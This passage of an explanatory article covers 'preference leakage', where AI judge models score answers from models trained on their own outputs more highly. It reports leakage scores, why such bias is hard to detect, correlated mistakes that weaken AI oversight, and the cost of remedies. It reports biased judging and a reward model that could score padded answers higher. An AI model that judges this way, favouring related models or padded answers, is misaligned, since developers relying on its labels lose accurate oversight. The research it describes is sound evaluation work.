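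The score between GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. Between Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, and between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. The near-zero score could mean that neither GPT-4o nor Llama favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences, since the score only detects favouritism on which the judges differ.

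The researchers tested the other relationships with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

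Leakage was almost as strong when the judge's influence reached the student through an intermediate model. It also increased with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no clear level below which it disappeared.

Most of these students had learned to imitate the generator's answers. When the related model only labelled pairs for DPO, the score dropped to 5.2%. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that DPO leads to less memorisation. Another reason may be that a model which only labels answers doesn't pass on its own writing style. The DPO setup is the closest to ordinary AI labelling, so leakage is probably a bigger problem when a related model also writes the answers.

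### Why leakage is hard to detect

A developer can't find leakage by asking the judge which answers came from its student. When Li, Sun and colleagues tried this, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small text classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three students had written an answer, so the students carry recognisable traces of their generators. Rewriting the answers to remove style reduced the leakage score between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. Changing the wording reduced it slightly less.

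Developers also rarely publish their training data, so an outsider often can't tell whether a judge and a student are related. Models can make similar mistakes without any known relationship. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the same questions the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy, and this wasn't limited to models from the same family. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable.

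### What the remedies cost

Fresh human labels are the most direct check, but they are expensive. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* earned $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair, partly because they wrote a reason for each of their five verdicts, so each pair cost $5. Measuring an agreement rate to within about three percentage points would take 1,000 pairs, or $5,000. The fixed-budget study's much smaller check of its AI judge could miss a bias of ten percentage points.

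A smaller set of human labels can still correct a judge, but Xia and colleagues warn that simply mixing them with the AI labels generally leaves the bias in place. Li, Sun and colleagues compared several ways of reducing GPT-4's favouritism towards its student models, using human labels as the standard. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Giving the judge extra instructions or paraphrasing the answers didn't help. Kohli cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no correction can reduce the number of reliable labels needed by more than half.

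Questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems or coding tasks with tests, can be scored without relying on the judge's taste, and scoring them takes little work once someone has written the checks. Leakage was also weakest on maths questions. But these questions cover only part of what people ask, and they can't show which of two correct answers is clearer or kinder. A reward model could pass all these tests and still score padded answers higher in ordinary conversation.

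An unrelated judge costs little more per label, but the developer has to keep a strong model out of both data generation and labelling. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends reserving a model or family for evaluation, but notes that overlapping training text may preserve the bias anyway. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges from different families agreed about as much as judges from the same family. A panel is a poor substitute, since Kohli's nine judges needed nine times as many calls as one judge but gave the equivalent of about two independent votes.

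None of these checks would reliably find a bias that judges share with ordinary annotators, such as trusting a confident but false answer. Finding such a bias requires people to check the facts themselves, as Hosking and colleagues did for 300 answers. Labels made this way would probably cost well over $5 each.
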